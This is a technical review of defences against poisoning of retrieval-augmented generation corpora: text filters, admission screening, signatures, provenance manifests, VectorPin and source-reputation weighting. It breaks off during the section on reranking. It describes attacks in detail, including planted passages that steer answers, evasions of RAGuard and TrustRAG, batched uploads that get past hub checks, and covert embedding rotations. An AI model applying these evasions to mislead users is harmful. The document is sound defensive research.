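# External trust anchors for retrieved knowledge: provenance, source reputation and verified knowledge bases as defences against poisoning

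## Poisoned retrieval and the case for signals outside the text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents the system fetches for that question, as well as what it learned in training. Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity work this way, as do many in-house assistants that answer from a company's own files. Retrieval keeps answers current and gives readers a source to check, but anyone who can get a document into the collection can gain some control over the answer. Researchers call the deliberate use of that control *poisoning*.

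Most published defences against poisoning examine the text of the documents, or statistics computed from it, for signs of tampering. A smaller group relies on proof of where a document came from, the track record of its source, or a body of facts checked beforehand, none of which an attacker can simply write into a document. Whether these defences are worth using depends on how poisoning works and how well the text-based defences stop it.

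### How a planted document changes an answer

Before a RAG system takes any questions, its operator gathers a *corpus*, the collection of documents the system can fetch from, and cuts it into passages. An encoder, which is a neural network, converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The system stores the embeddings in an index for fast lookup.

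When a question Q arrives, the *retriever* embeds it too and computes a similarity score for each passage T, S(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T)). Here f and g are the encoders for questions and passages, and sim is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages, where k is often five or ten. The system pastes them into a prompt next to the question, and the language model writes its answer from them. In the basic design, no step considers who wrote a passage, so an encyclopedia article and an anonymous forum post are ranked on similarity alone.

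*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) described the attack in a form that much later work has adopted. The attacker picks a target question and a target answer, which in the paper's example are "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker cannot see the corpus, and cannot query or modify the language model. In the "black-box" version, the attacker cannot access the retriever either. The attacker can still add a few texts to the corpus by editing Wikipedia pages, publishing on a site that the system crawls, or acting from inside a company with its own document store. An earlier study cited in the paper conservatively estimated that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents were open to malicious editing.

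A planted text has to meet two conditions. The *retrieval condition* is that its embedding must be close enough to the question's to reach the top k. The *generation condition* is that the language model must produce the attacker's answer when given the text as context. Improving a text for one condition can weaken it for the other. For example, a text that only repeats the question is very close to it but contains nothing to mislead the model. Every defence either makes at least one condition harder to meet or keeps the text out of the corpus.

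The standard measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. With five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones, Zou and colleagues reached 97% in the black-box setting on Natural Questions (NQ), a common question-answering benchmark. The size of the corpus gave almost no protection because the system uses only the few passages nearest the question.

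That figure is out of date. The language model behind it, Google's PaLM 2, is no longer available. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the same attack against GPT-4o-mini and measured 62%. They attribute the difference to the change of model. Across ten models of that period, the rate ranged from 54% to 76%, so none was close to immune, though all ten have since had successors.

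They also built two enlarged versions of each dataset by adding texts that contain the correct answer. On NQ, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with the medium addition and to 3% with the large one. In the original dataset, most questions retrieve only one correct passage, which five planted ones outnumber. This fits an observation in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. However, one version of CorruptRAG, an attack introduced in that paper that makes each planted text more persuasive, still succeeded on 50% of questions with the medium addition and 20% with the large one. Obscure questions that only one good page on the web answers also remain vulnerable, however large the corpus gets.

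Zhang and colleagues also tested seven defences. Against black-box PoisonedRAG on the original NQ data, they found the following.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before retrieval | 62% | 25% |
| Norm filter | Drops passages whose embeddings have an unusual magnitude | 61% | 27% |
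| Perplexity filter | Drops passages whose wording is statistically improbable | 60% | 27% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge | 58% | 39% |
| InstructRAG | Prompts the model to examine the passages critically | 57% | 39% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from passages in isolation, then combines the answers | 31% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | Clusters passages and filters out those at odds with the model's knowledge or with other evidence | 5% | 68% |

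The two filters that look for odd-looking text had almost no effect, since the planted texts read like ordinary prose. TrustRAG did far better. With it, the system gave the attacker's answer to 5% of the questions and the right answer to 68%, but it gave neither to about a quarter of them.

### What the success rate leaves out

That missing quarter is a reason to read attack success rates alongside other figures. A system that declines every question has an attack success rate of zero. An evaluation of a defence should therefore also report the *refusal rate*, the share of questions the system declines to answer, and the *clean accuracy*, the share it answers correctly when no attack is under way. A defence that blocks attacks by withholding honest documents will do worse on these measures.

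Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, propose a stricter way to measure a defence's effect. For each question they save four answers, covering clean and poisoned retrieval with the defence off and on. This lets them separate the attacks a defence prevents (P) from the wrong answers it introduces on questions where the attack had failed (J). The net gain is N = P − J. They tested their adaptation of TrustRAG on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts, with one planted passage per question. It prevented 20 attacks but seemed to introduce 20 wrong answers on other questions, so the number of answers containing the attacker's string stayed at 60.

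Much of that apparent failure came from the scoring. Many studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output, so an output such as "one source claims it was Tim Cook, but this looks wrong" counts as a success. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed answers, 16 of the 20 preventions held up but only 6 of the 20 introductions did. In the other 14, the output mentioned the planted answer but questioned or rejected it. A language model used to judge whether each output endorsed the attacker's answer counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. On NQ, TrustRAG looked worse than a keyword-voting defence by string matching (46 against 42) but much better by judged endorsement (7 against 20), so success rates from papers with different scoring rules should not be ranked together. The judge's verdicts were uncertain for nine or ten HotpotQA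 answers in each condition, so its counts are not exact either.

It also helps to know whether the planted text reached the model at all. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) measures this with *poison retrieval recall*, the fraction of the passages planted for a question that appear in the raw top k before any defence acts. If that number is low, the defence may look effective only because the attack was poor.

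The last thing to check is whether the attacker knew about the defence. An *adaptive* attacker knows about it and adjusts the planted text accordingly. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protection research, finds that defences that appear to work routinely fail against adaptive attackers.

### Filters that read the text

*DenialRAG* (2026) observes that Paraphrasing, InstructRAG, RobustRAG, AstuteRAG and TrustRAG all act after the poisoned document has entered the corpus. They can use only the question, the retrieved passages and the model's own knowledge. The general worry about such methods, as *RAGSentinel* (2026) states it, is that poisoned documents are on topic, fluent and plausible by design, so a defence that looks only at surface features of text operates on "exactly the space the attacker controls".

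Published evaluations report near-perfect detection for several text filters, which seems to contradict this argument from principle. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) offers an explanation for those results, which requires some definitions. A filter gives each retrieved passage a suspicion score and removes those beyond some threshold. The *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, is the share of poisoned passages that get through. The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest passages that the filter removes. Moving the threshold trades one rate for the other, so a miss rate means little by itself. For example, a filter that removes every passage has a miss rate of zero.

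*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a filter's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1.0 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Kumar and Sahaym noticed that the released PoisonedRAG code begins every planted passage with the exact target question. Real documents seldom contain a user's exact question, so its presence suggests that a passage is poisoned. A detector that did little more than look for the question in the passage scored an AUROC of 1.000 on the unmodified NQ passages. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the opening question and changed nothing else, the retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages for their target questions, so the attack remained viable.

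They tested both versions against RAGuard, a published filter that compares how predictable the two halves of a passage are and checks whether the passage resembles the question too closely. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 before the change to 0.758 after it. Its miss rate rose from 0.191 to 0.763, which means it let through nearly four of every five planted passages instead of about one. Its false-positive rate stayed near 6%. The false claims were identical in both runs, so RAGuard had mostly been detecting the attackers' formatting.

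TrustRAG's filtering stage still worked after this edit, with a miss rate of only 0.070. It looks for groups of near-duplicate passages, and the same attack also plants five similar texts per question. But on a medical corpus, where the planted texts were much shorter than the genuine ones, Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length with shuffled, meaningless words, and TrustRAG's miss rate rose from zero to 0.827. Even on NQ, where the filter succeeded, it often discarded every passage. When they ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five passages for each question, all five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter returned no passages for 84. Discarding everything is a sensible response to a wholly poisoned set, but it leaves the user with no documents to read.

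A filter can have a good AUROC and still be useless. On the padded medical texts, a detector that Kumar and Sahaym trained kept an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the poison at the threshold it was using. The detector still ranked the texts mostly correctly, but their scores had shifted to the harmless side of the threshold. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives would have cut the misses to 32.1%, but an operator could do this only if they knew the attack had changed. Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least 8 used poison containing the target question, another 5 used poison with a giveaway length or repetition, and 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

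The experiment has limits. Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own version of RAGuard from its description, tested 40 questions per corpus, and used corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, where the field commonly uses millions. *Divide and Doubt* uses the full 2.7 million passages for NQ and 5.2 million for HotpotQA. The exact rates would surely change at that scale. But the key comparison changes only one feature of the poison and keeps the corpus, questions and filter fixed, so a drop that large is hard to attribute to anything else.

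Methods that examine retrieval scores instead of wording have a related weakness. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for statistical irregularities in the retrieved set. With one planted passage in the context, one detector intercepted 59 of 60 successful attacks, but with five it intercepted none. A planted passage stands out among genuine ones, but not when all the passages around it are also planted.

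### Screening documents on arrival

If filtering at question time comes too late, the natural alternative is *admission control*, a set of checks that a document must pass before the system indexes it. Some checks look for "hubs", documents that the system would retrieve for a great many different questions because their embeddings are close to all of them. The operator keeps a set of sample questions, counts how many would retrieve the new document, and rejects it if the count is too high.

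*Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) shows how a patient attacker can get round this. The attacker submits ten documents instead of one conspicuous one, each relevant to a single target question and to almost none of the sample questions. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, ten such documents filled all ten retrieved places. When Pathak and Sharma connected the index to a language model (Qwen2.5-7B) and wrote the documents as ordinary sentences, the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions, compared with none when the planted documents were absent.

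An operator might respond by looking at uploads in batches, since ten documents crowding round one point look suspicious together. The trouble is that honest people upload in batches too. Somebody who adds a set of papers on a rare disease also produces a tight group of documents in a part of the embedding space where the corpus had little before. Pathak and Sharma argue that an attacker can shape the batch to look like that upload, and they give the argument a mathematical form. Let A be the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of honest ones. For any test of the kind they consider,

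share of attacks caught − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far two distributions differ: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. If the distance were 0.03, a test that rejected 1% of honest batches could catch at most 4% of attacks, however clever its design. The attacker chooses the shape of the batch and so can make the distance as small as the geometry permits.

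The inequality is standard statistics and holds under modest assumptions. The test can use only the embeddings of the documents that arrive together and the operator's sample questions, and attack and honest batches must be the same size. Pathak and Sharma also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the encoder, the sample questions and the threshold, and that the system does not check who is uploading. They say the result does not cover defences that use provenance or monitor which questions later retrieve the documents.

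The argument depends on the distance being close to zero, which Pathak and Sharma had to measure. They trained a classifier on thousands of attack and honest batches. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of the honest stream, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of honest niche uploads. However, they had constructed those niche uploads by taking batches of real documents and moving their embeddings to the sparse regions where an attack has to sit. The same classifier perfectly separated attacks from honest batches left in their natural positions, including batches on thinly covered topics.

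So the result is weaker than the paper's summary, which refers to every filter at ingestion. An operator whose contributors never upload on unfamiliar subjects could reject any document that falls in an empty region and lose little. The argument does apply to a corpus meant to grow into new subjects, because such a rule would reject the material it most needs. The result also doesn't cover a gate that reads the documents' words and checks their claims against other evidence. Pathak and Sharma tried only one test that reads the text, a perplexity filter, and it flagged none of their fluently written attack documents.

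The paper's own defence uses a signal from outside the text, the range of questions for which documents are retrieved. Documents on a genuine new topic are retrieved for many different questions, while a batch of planted documents is retrieved only for those it targets. A detector that combined this signal with the documents' age caught every attack in the paper's test at a 1% false-positive rate. Demand is easy to fake, though, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker could defeat the detector by sending fake queries, targeting popular questions, or planting documents slowly.

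### Three kinds of external trust anchor

An *external trust anchor* is a signal about a document that does not come from its text and that the attacker is assumed to be unable to forge easily. Dates, signs of authority and claims to report the latest data do not qualify when they appear in the text, and Kumar and Sahaym point out that some attack texts already include them. An author field that the uploader fills in does not qualify either. In Kumar and Sahaym's threat model, the attacker controls all the text and every self-declared field, while an outside identity provider vouches for who owns which source. If that provider gives out new identities without restriction, the anchor fails because one person may hold a hundred accounts.

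Proof of origin acts earliest, when documents enter the corpus. The operator checks each document's cryptographic fingerprint or signature, or consults a list of approved documents, and refuses to index any that fail. To get through, an attacker has to steal a key, compromise an approved publisher or corrupt the list. Pathak and Sharma describe this as moving the problem from geometry to identity, and they note that it requires infrastructure for establishing identity, which open channels such as forums and crawled web pages mostly lack.

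The system uses source reputation later, when it ranks passages or weighs conflicting answers. Documents from a source with a good record count for more, so an attacker needs a well-regarded outlet or enough time to build a good reputation. Kumar and Sahaym add such a rule to their detector but claim no detection result for it, because the source label in their data identified the poison perfectly.

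An operator can restrict the corpus to verified documents, or keep a separate store of verified facts and compare a draft answer with it before the user sees it. An attacker then has to get a falsehood past the checkers or pick a question that the verified material does not cover.

Little research on defences deals mainly with the integrity and provenance of the corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 works from May 2020 to April 2026, of which 64 are mainly about attacks, 56 about defences and 15 about evaluation. Of the attacks, 42 begin by poisoning the corpus. Only four of the defences focus on corpus integrity and provenance, and two of those trace a bad answer back to the responsible passages after the fact. The count somewhat understates the work on external anchors, because the survey puts each paper in one category and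 classes the weighting of sources by credibility as retrieval. The 135 works are also a selection, which experts made from 552 eligible papers after a language model had done the screening. Neither caveat is enough to explain the gap between 42 attacks and four defences.

The anchors also establish different things, which are easy to confuse. *Authenticity* concerns who issued a document and whether anyone has altered it since. *Reliability* is how often a source's statements turn out to be correct. *Truth* is a property of an individual statement. Suppose a health agency with an excellent record publishes a leaflet with a valid signature but a misprinted dose, and an anonymous post gives the correct dose. The post has no verified issuer or track record, so a system that relies on authenticity and reliability will prefer the leaflet.

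Proof of origin establishes only that a text is authentic. A source's reputation indicates how likely its statements are to be true, which is useful over many questions but can mislead on any one of them. Only checked facts bear directly on truth, and only for the statements that someone has checked. Kumar and Sahaym exclude "a fluent falsehood with legitimate provenance" from their threat model. That is reasonable for a study of text filters, but it leaves open the case that an attacker facing external anchors has most reason to pursue. If someone made the malicious Wikipedia edit that Zou and colleagues had in mind, for example, a fingerprint taken afterwards would match the page, and Wikipedia's reputation would count in favour of the false sentence.

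## Proving a document's origin with hashes, signatures and manifests

A document's hash is useful only if someone computes it when the text can be trusted, such as when a health agency releases a guideline or an employee reads a report and approves it for the company's assistant. A system can later use standard cryptography to check that its copy has not changed since then. The harder problems are choosing whose signatures to accept and keeping the proof attached while a RAG pipeline splits the document, turns it into embeddings and passes pieces of it to a language model.

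### From a file to a logged signature

The publisher starts by hashing the document. A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file, so the hash identifies the file.

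A hash alone doesn't show who issued the document, because anyone who alters the text can compute a new hash. The publisher therefore signs the hash, using a pair of mathematically related keys. The private key, sk, stays secret, and the public key, pk, goes to everyone. For a document d with hash H(d), the publisher computes

signature = Sign(sk, H(d)),

and anyone can then run Verify(pk, H(d), signature). The result is "valid" only if someone with the private key signed exactly that hash.

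Users also need to know whose public key they have. *Certifying Provenance of Scientific Datasets with Self-sovereign Identity and Verifiable Credentials* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2020) explains why including the key with the data isn't enough. An attacker could repackage a dataset with a fake certificate, sign it with their own key and include that key, and the package would appear valid. The publisher has to put the key somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as its official website, and users have to learn that location through a channel they already trust.

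The publisher can also enter the signature in a *transparency log*, a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or change old ones unnoticed. The operator hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, summarises the whole list. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry is in a log of n entries, the operator supplies about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

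If users accept only logged signatures, a thief can still misuse a stolen key but has to leave a public record, which the real publisher can find by watching the log for signatures under its own key. The log also dates each signature, so a key stolen in June need not cast doubt on everything signed in March. These protections depend on outsiders comparing the roots they receive, since a dishonest log operator could show the publisher one list and everyone else another.

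Before indexing a document, the RAG operator recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, looks for the log entry and checks that the key belongs to a publisher it accepts. An operator can also keep a *manifest*, a list of approved documents with the hash of each, and refuse to index anything else. A manifest requires no cooperation from publishers, so it works for unsigned pages too, but someone has to approve every new version. If the operator signs the whole manifest, it can also detect missing documents, which it can't do with only a separate signature on each document. Deletions matter because removing correct documents makes it easier for planted ones to outnumber those that remain.

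The last check comes at retrieval. An attacker with access to the store can alter a document after it has passed admission, so the system should hash the fetched text and compare the result with the recorded hash before passing the text to the model. Hashing a few passages takes far less time than generating an answer.

### A changed number and a new key

Suppose an agency publishes a guideline containing the sentence "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg". It signs the file, posts its public key on its website and logs the signature. An attacker then takes over a mirror site where a hospital's assistant gets its documents, and changes 40 to 80. When the hospital recomputes the hash, the result differs from the one the agency signed, and verification fails. The attacker can't produce a valid signature for the altered file without the agency's private key. Verification catches the change even though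 a text filter would find nothing odd in the altered guideline.

The attacker then gives up on imitating the agency's signature and instead registers a plausible web address, creates their own pair of keys, writes a guideline that recommends 80 mg, and signs it. The hash matches, the signature is valid, the public key is where it should be, and the log contains the entry. Every cryptographic check succeeds because the holder of that key did issue that text.

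The hospital's protection against this second attack is its list of accepted publishers. If it accepts only the keys of five named agencies, its software will reject the false guideline as signed by an unknown key. If it accepts any valid signature, the guideline will enter the index. Signatures stop outsiders from posing as a listed publisher, but they don't protect against false statements from a publisher on the list.

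### Attaching claims to a known issuer

A reader can't tell from a signature on a hash alone whether the signer claims to have written the document, reviewed it or only received it. *Verifiable Credentials*, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), give such claims a form that software can read. A credential is a signed statement by an issuer about a subject. For example, an agency could issue one stating that the document with a certain hash is its current guideline on a certain drug. The issuer has a *decentralised identifier*, an address that leads to a file containing the issuer's public key.

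Barclay and colleagues built a demonstration for datasets, with a fictitious university as the issuer. They used did:web, a version of the scheme in which an organisation hosts its key file at a fixed place on its own website. This ties the key to an identity that people already recognise, but it is secure only if no one except authorised staff can upload files there.

The scheme still leaves the operator to decide whom to trust. Barclay and colleagues note that assuring users that an identifier belongs to a known authority is a governance problem, which calls for a list of approved issuers or a similar record. Credentials are also open to *replay*, in which somebody presents a genuine credential that no longer applies. Barclay and colleagues suggest that the verifier send the credential's holder a random number to sign, which shows that the holder still stands behind the credential. This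 would work if the agency ran a service that answered such requests, but it can't be done with only a copy of the guideline that a crawler saved two years ago.

When the issuer of a credential fills in an author, a review date and a note that two experts approved the text, the signature prevents others from changing those fields but doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked them. Rhodes and Kang (2026) make the same distinction in *Beyond the Document* about their company's signed document packages, which include provenance records. They say that an author's declaration of where the material came from is not a verified record of how the work was carried out.

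### Signing passages and embeddings

In a RAG system, the language model receives passages of extracted text, not the signed file. The parser that extracts the text may discard everything else, including an attached signature or credential. Even if the system keeps the signature, it covers the whole file, such as a 40-page PDF, and the hash of a single passage will not match the hash of that file.

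A publisher could make each paragraph of a document verifiable by building a Merkle tree over the paragraphs and signing its root. Anyone could then verify one paragraph of a thousand-paragraph document with about ten extra hashes, but only if the retrieval system's operator splits the text in the same places as the publisher. A more flexible option is for the operator's ingestion service to verify the original file and then sign each passage with its own key. Users must then trust the service to parse files correctly and sign only passages from verified files.

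A correctly signed excerpt can still mislead if the signed record doesn't identify the section it came from. A paragraph from the guideline's appendix on withdrawn recommendations would then have the same proof of origin as a paragraph from the current advice.

Embeddings need protection as well, because the retriever searches them rather than the text. Someone with write access to the database could change a passage's embedding, without changing its text, so that the passage is retrieved for a different question or for none. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) studies a different attack on unprotected embeddings, in which an insider hides confidential data in small changes to them and later recovers it from a backup. The attack steals data rather than poisoning retrieval, but the experiments show how hard altered embeddings are to detect statistically.

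Wanger trained two standard anomaly detectors on unmodified embeddings. When changes clearly moved an embedding's direction, at least one of them reached an AUROC of 0.85 or higher. Neither could detect small rotations, which leave intact the statistics that the detectors use. Across four embedding models, the AUROC for these rotations stayed between 0.496 and 0.508, no better than guessing, and tests on two public collections totalling over 26,000 passages gave the same result. Larger rotations, which can carry more hidden data, were detectable on real text. However, an attacker who could consult the detectors and adjust the changes drove the AUROC of both to near zero.

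Wanger proposes a protocol called VectorPin, in which the embedding service creates a "pin" for each vector as soon as the embedding model produces it. The pin contains a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector's exact bytes, the model's name and the time. The service signs the pin and stores it with the vector. A verifier that has the public key, the text and the vector can then distinguish several kinds of alteration.

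| What happened | Result of a full VectorPin check |
|---|---|
| Someone altered the stored vector | Vector tampered |
| Someone replaced the passage's text | Source mismatch |
| Someone made a new pin with their own key | Unknown key or invalid signature |
| The pin names a different embedding model from the one expected | Model mismatch |
| Someone copied a passage, its vector and its pin into another collection | OK, unless the pin also names the collection or record |
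| Someone falsified the document before the system embedded it | OK |
| Someone with the private key signed a malicious vector | OK |

The detections in this table follow from the design, because any change to a vector changes its hash. The software's automated tests exercise them, but Wanger does not present them as experimental results. The guarantee covers only what happens after embedding. If an attack like PoisonedRAG submitted false documents through the normal channel, they would all receive valid pins.

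The cryptography takes little code, about a hundred lines by Wanger's estimate. The organisational work is probably greater. The operator has to store the private key securely, distribute public keys to every service that checks pins, and issue new pins whenever it changes the embedding model. Some databases also compress vectors and return only approximations of the originals. Because rounding changes an exact hash, checking these approximations would falsely indicate tampering.

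Wanger's protocol allows a quick check at retrieval that verifies only the signature on the pin, and leaves full verification to a nightly or hourly audit. The quick check doesn't compare the pin with the vector or the text, so an altered passage could keep influencing answers until the next audit. An operator concerned about poisoning would do better to recompute both hashes for the few passages it retrieves. It would still need the audit, because a check at retrieval can't catch a vector altered so that its passage is never retrieved.

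### From the passages to the answer

Suppose the hospital's assistant retrieves the agency's signed guideline along with four other passages, and its answer cites the guideline. A reader who follows the citation finds a valid signature, but the dose in the answer could still have come from one of the other four passages. *ProvenAI* (2026) addresses this problem with a tool for measuring how retrieved documents shape an answer. The paper points out that passages outside the cited set can shape the answer even when every document in the pipeline is authentic and every citation refers to a passage the system retrieved.

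An auditable system has to record more than the citations. Xu and colleagues list Shukla and Joshi's *Proof-Carrying Answers* (2025) as one of four defences under corpus integrity and provenance, and describe it as binding cryptographic provenance to the path from evidence to answer. If a system signs the question, the hashes of the retrieved passages and the answer together, nobody can later swap the evidence or deny that a certain passage was in the prompt. But the signature doesn't show whether the evidence supports the answer.

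When one company runs retrieval for another, the customer can't see the index, so it can't tell whether the provider searched the promised documents or substituted others. Several groups have tackled this with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a checker verify that a computation followed certain rules without seeing the private data involved. *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the returned results are consistent with the search method the two parties agreed on. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for a common type of index that groups vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the question. Its proof covers the choice of clusters, the scoring of every candidate in them and the selection of the top k. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses providers that skip retrieval altogether or overstate the quality of their data.

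Proving that a large language model then processed those passages correctly is much harder. In *Beyond Training*, a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, Ansari (2026) judges that proofs for the largest models cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable, and places the technique among those needing roughly five to ten years of further research. None of these proofs shows whether the documents are trustworthy. If the agreed index contains a planted passage, the provider can still prove that it retrieved the passage correctly.

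### Standards from software and media

Software developers have had to solve much of this problem because many parties handle a program before users install it. Wanger describes three systems that a RAG operator could borrow. *Sigstore* lets a developer sign software with a short-lived certificate and records the developer's identity in a transparency log, which reduces the need to guard a long-lived key. *In-toto* adds a signed statement for every step in a process. *SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of assurance, so an operator can state how strict its process is.

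For a RAG corpus, in-toto statements could cover fetching a document, extracting its text, splitting it and embedding it. Each would record the step's input and output, so a verifier could trace a passage back to the signed file even if parsing had removed the signature. Wanger recommends using in-toto up to embedding and VectorPin from then on, and rejecting anything that fails either check. That suits an in-house corpus, where one organisation controls all the steps. For a page from the open web, the chain starts when the crawler fetches it, so it doesn't record how the text got onto the page.

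The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) attaches signed manifests to images, video and audio. Each manifest records the device that captured the content, the edits made since and claims about who made them. Wanger suggests similar credentials for documents, to show whether a source changed before the system embedded it.

This approach works poorly for text on the web because people copy text without copying the file. If a medical blog quotes two paragraphs of the agency's guideline, the new page lacks the original file and its manifest, and the hash of the quotation doesn't match anything the agency signed. If a newspaper corrects a spelling mistake in an agency report, the signature no longer verifies, just as it wouldn't if an attacker changed a dose. A failed or missing signature is therefore weak evidence of poisoning on the open web, because honest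 copying also produces failed and missing signatures.

A web-scale system that refuses unsigned text loses a great deal of honest material, but if it accepts unsigned text, an attacker can simply leave the signature off. The operator can instead favour signed documents over unsigned ones, or use a signed corpus for questions where mistakes have serious consequences.

An encrypted connection to a website is a partial substitute for a signed document. It lets a crawler confirm that a page came from the server for a particular domain, but it doesn't produce a signature on the text that a third party could check later. The crawler can sign its own record of what text it received, from which domain and on what day. Anyone who trusts the crawler then has some proof of origin, although the record identifies only the site. If the site allows open editing or user comments, the record is little evidence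 of who wrote a particular sentence.

### What commercial systems provide

Ansari compared the retrieval features of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mainly using documentation saved on 22 May 2026. All four can retrieve documents and link answers to sources, but none provides cryptographic provenance for the documents in the corpus. The model generates the citations, so they are not a tamper-evident record of where an answer came from.

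Ansari rates this kind of logging as "currently deployable", which means only that the basic technology is in commercial use. It rates much worse on resistance to attack. Ansari considered twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as the company that deploys the model or the person who uses it. Retrieval logs and citations gave adequate protection against none of them, partial protection against four and inadequate protection against two. The other six did not apply.

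According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google already sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning in production, so that they can detect changes when a customer sends it back in a later request. The same cryptography would work for a customer's documents, but applying it would take more design work because someone would have to decide who signs the documents and when.

The underlying vector databases have the same gap. Wanger surveyed seven widely used vector stores (Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS) and found that none has built-in integrity checks or proof of provenance for stored vectors. Most do encrypt connections and control who can log in. Wanger argues that these products were developed to serve search and recommendation systems whose vectors were not confidential, and that the threat has not yet been serious enough to prompt developers to add these protections.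 Both surveys rely on documentation and cover only what comes with the product, so they don't rule out checks that operators have built themselves.

Some researchers have built systems that check signatures, though their experiments show little about how much the signatures contribute. *RAG-H* (Ceraku, 2026) describes a system for security analysts who use reports about current threats. When a report arrives, the system verifies any signature, checks the format, looks for hidden instructions and considers the source's reputation. It combines the results into one trust score, rejects reports with low scores and labels those with middling ones. Later stages rank the reports by credibility and remove suspicious lines.

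Ceraku tested the system on 300 documents, of which 90 were poisoned. For a typical question, about two of the five documents retrieved for an analyst's answer were still poisoned, down from about three without the defence. The system also scored lower than an undefended one on clean documents and lost more accuracy under attack, largely because it declined more questions and the scoring counted refusals as errors. These figures are for the whole pipeline, so it is unclear how much the signature check contributed. Combining everything into one score is also risky because, unless a failed signature leads to automatic rejection, a good reputation could outweigh clear proof that someone has altered the document.

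Rhodes and Kang recomputed the hashes for four signed packages and found that they matched the manifests, but they did not test whether the signatures traced back to trustworthy keys. The match shows that each package is consistent with its own manifest, but an attacker who rebuilt both together would pass the same test.

### Stolen keys and shared ledgers

Signing a corpus makthe private key an attacker's most valuable target. Wanger acknowledges that an attacker who has the key can produce valid pins for anything, and recommends replacing it regularly and keeping it in hardware that uses it without revealing it. Signing is still an improvement for the operator, who has to protect one secret instead of every record in the database. After a theft, the operator also has to find what the thief signed. For this purpose, Kapelinski and Kreutz's *RAGtrap* keeps a signed provenance entry for every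 passage, indexed by source.

A single operator that holds the key, the index and the list of approved publishers can also abuse that position or make a mistake that nobody else can catch. Andersen, Avalos and colleagues respond to malicious data in *D-RAG* (2025) by replacing the central database with a decentralised one built on a blockchain, an append-only log that many parties maintain together. An earlier version of the project, *Blockchain Based Privacy Preserving Framework for Distributed RAG* (2024), divides the database among specialised communities. Xu and colleagues describe the result as decentralising both provenance and access control.

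A blockchain can prevent any single participant from rewriting the history of what entered the corpus, provided that most participants are honest. The participants have to run the shared system and agree on every entry, which takes more work than writing to an ordinary database. They can also agree on something false, such as a guideline with the wrong dose, and the blockchain will then preserve the error.

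Other designs try to account for this by recording how trustworthy each source is. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) criticises earlier decentralised systems for typically assuming that all sources are fully reliable. Its system gives each source a reliability score, which a program on the blockchain updates and the participants verify jointly. *TrustRAG* (2026), unrelated to the clustering filter of the same name, has a committee assess credibility. It is meant for fields in which hospitals, regulators and financial institutions each hold part of the data and have no common curator. In both systems the blockchain can stop anyone from secretly changing a score, but it can't ensure that the score is accurate.

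## Weighting search results by the reputation of the source

A reliability score has no effect on answers until a system uses it, and the simplest place to use it is in the ranking of search results. A source-weighted retriever multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a *source prior*, a number that the operator assigns to the source before any question arrives:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s).

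Here q is the question, d is the document, s is the document's source or source type, and λ(s) is a prior between 0 and 1. The encoder and the language model stay the same, so an operator can add the rule to an existing system with a few lines of code.

### What the multiplication does

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this rule on health information, using the following priors.

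| Source type | Prior λ |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

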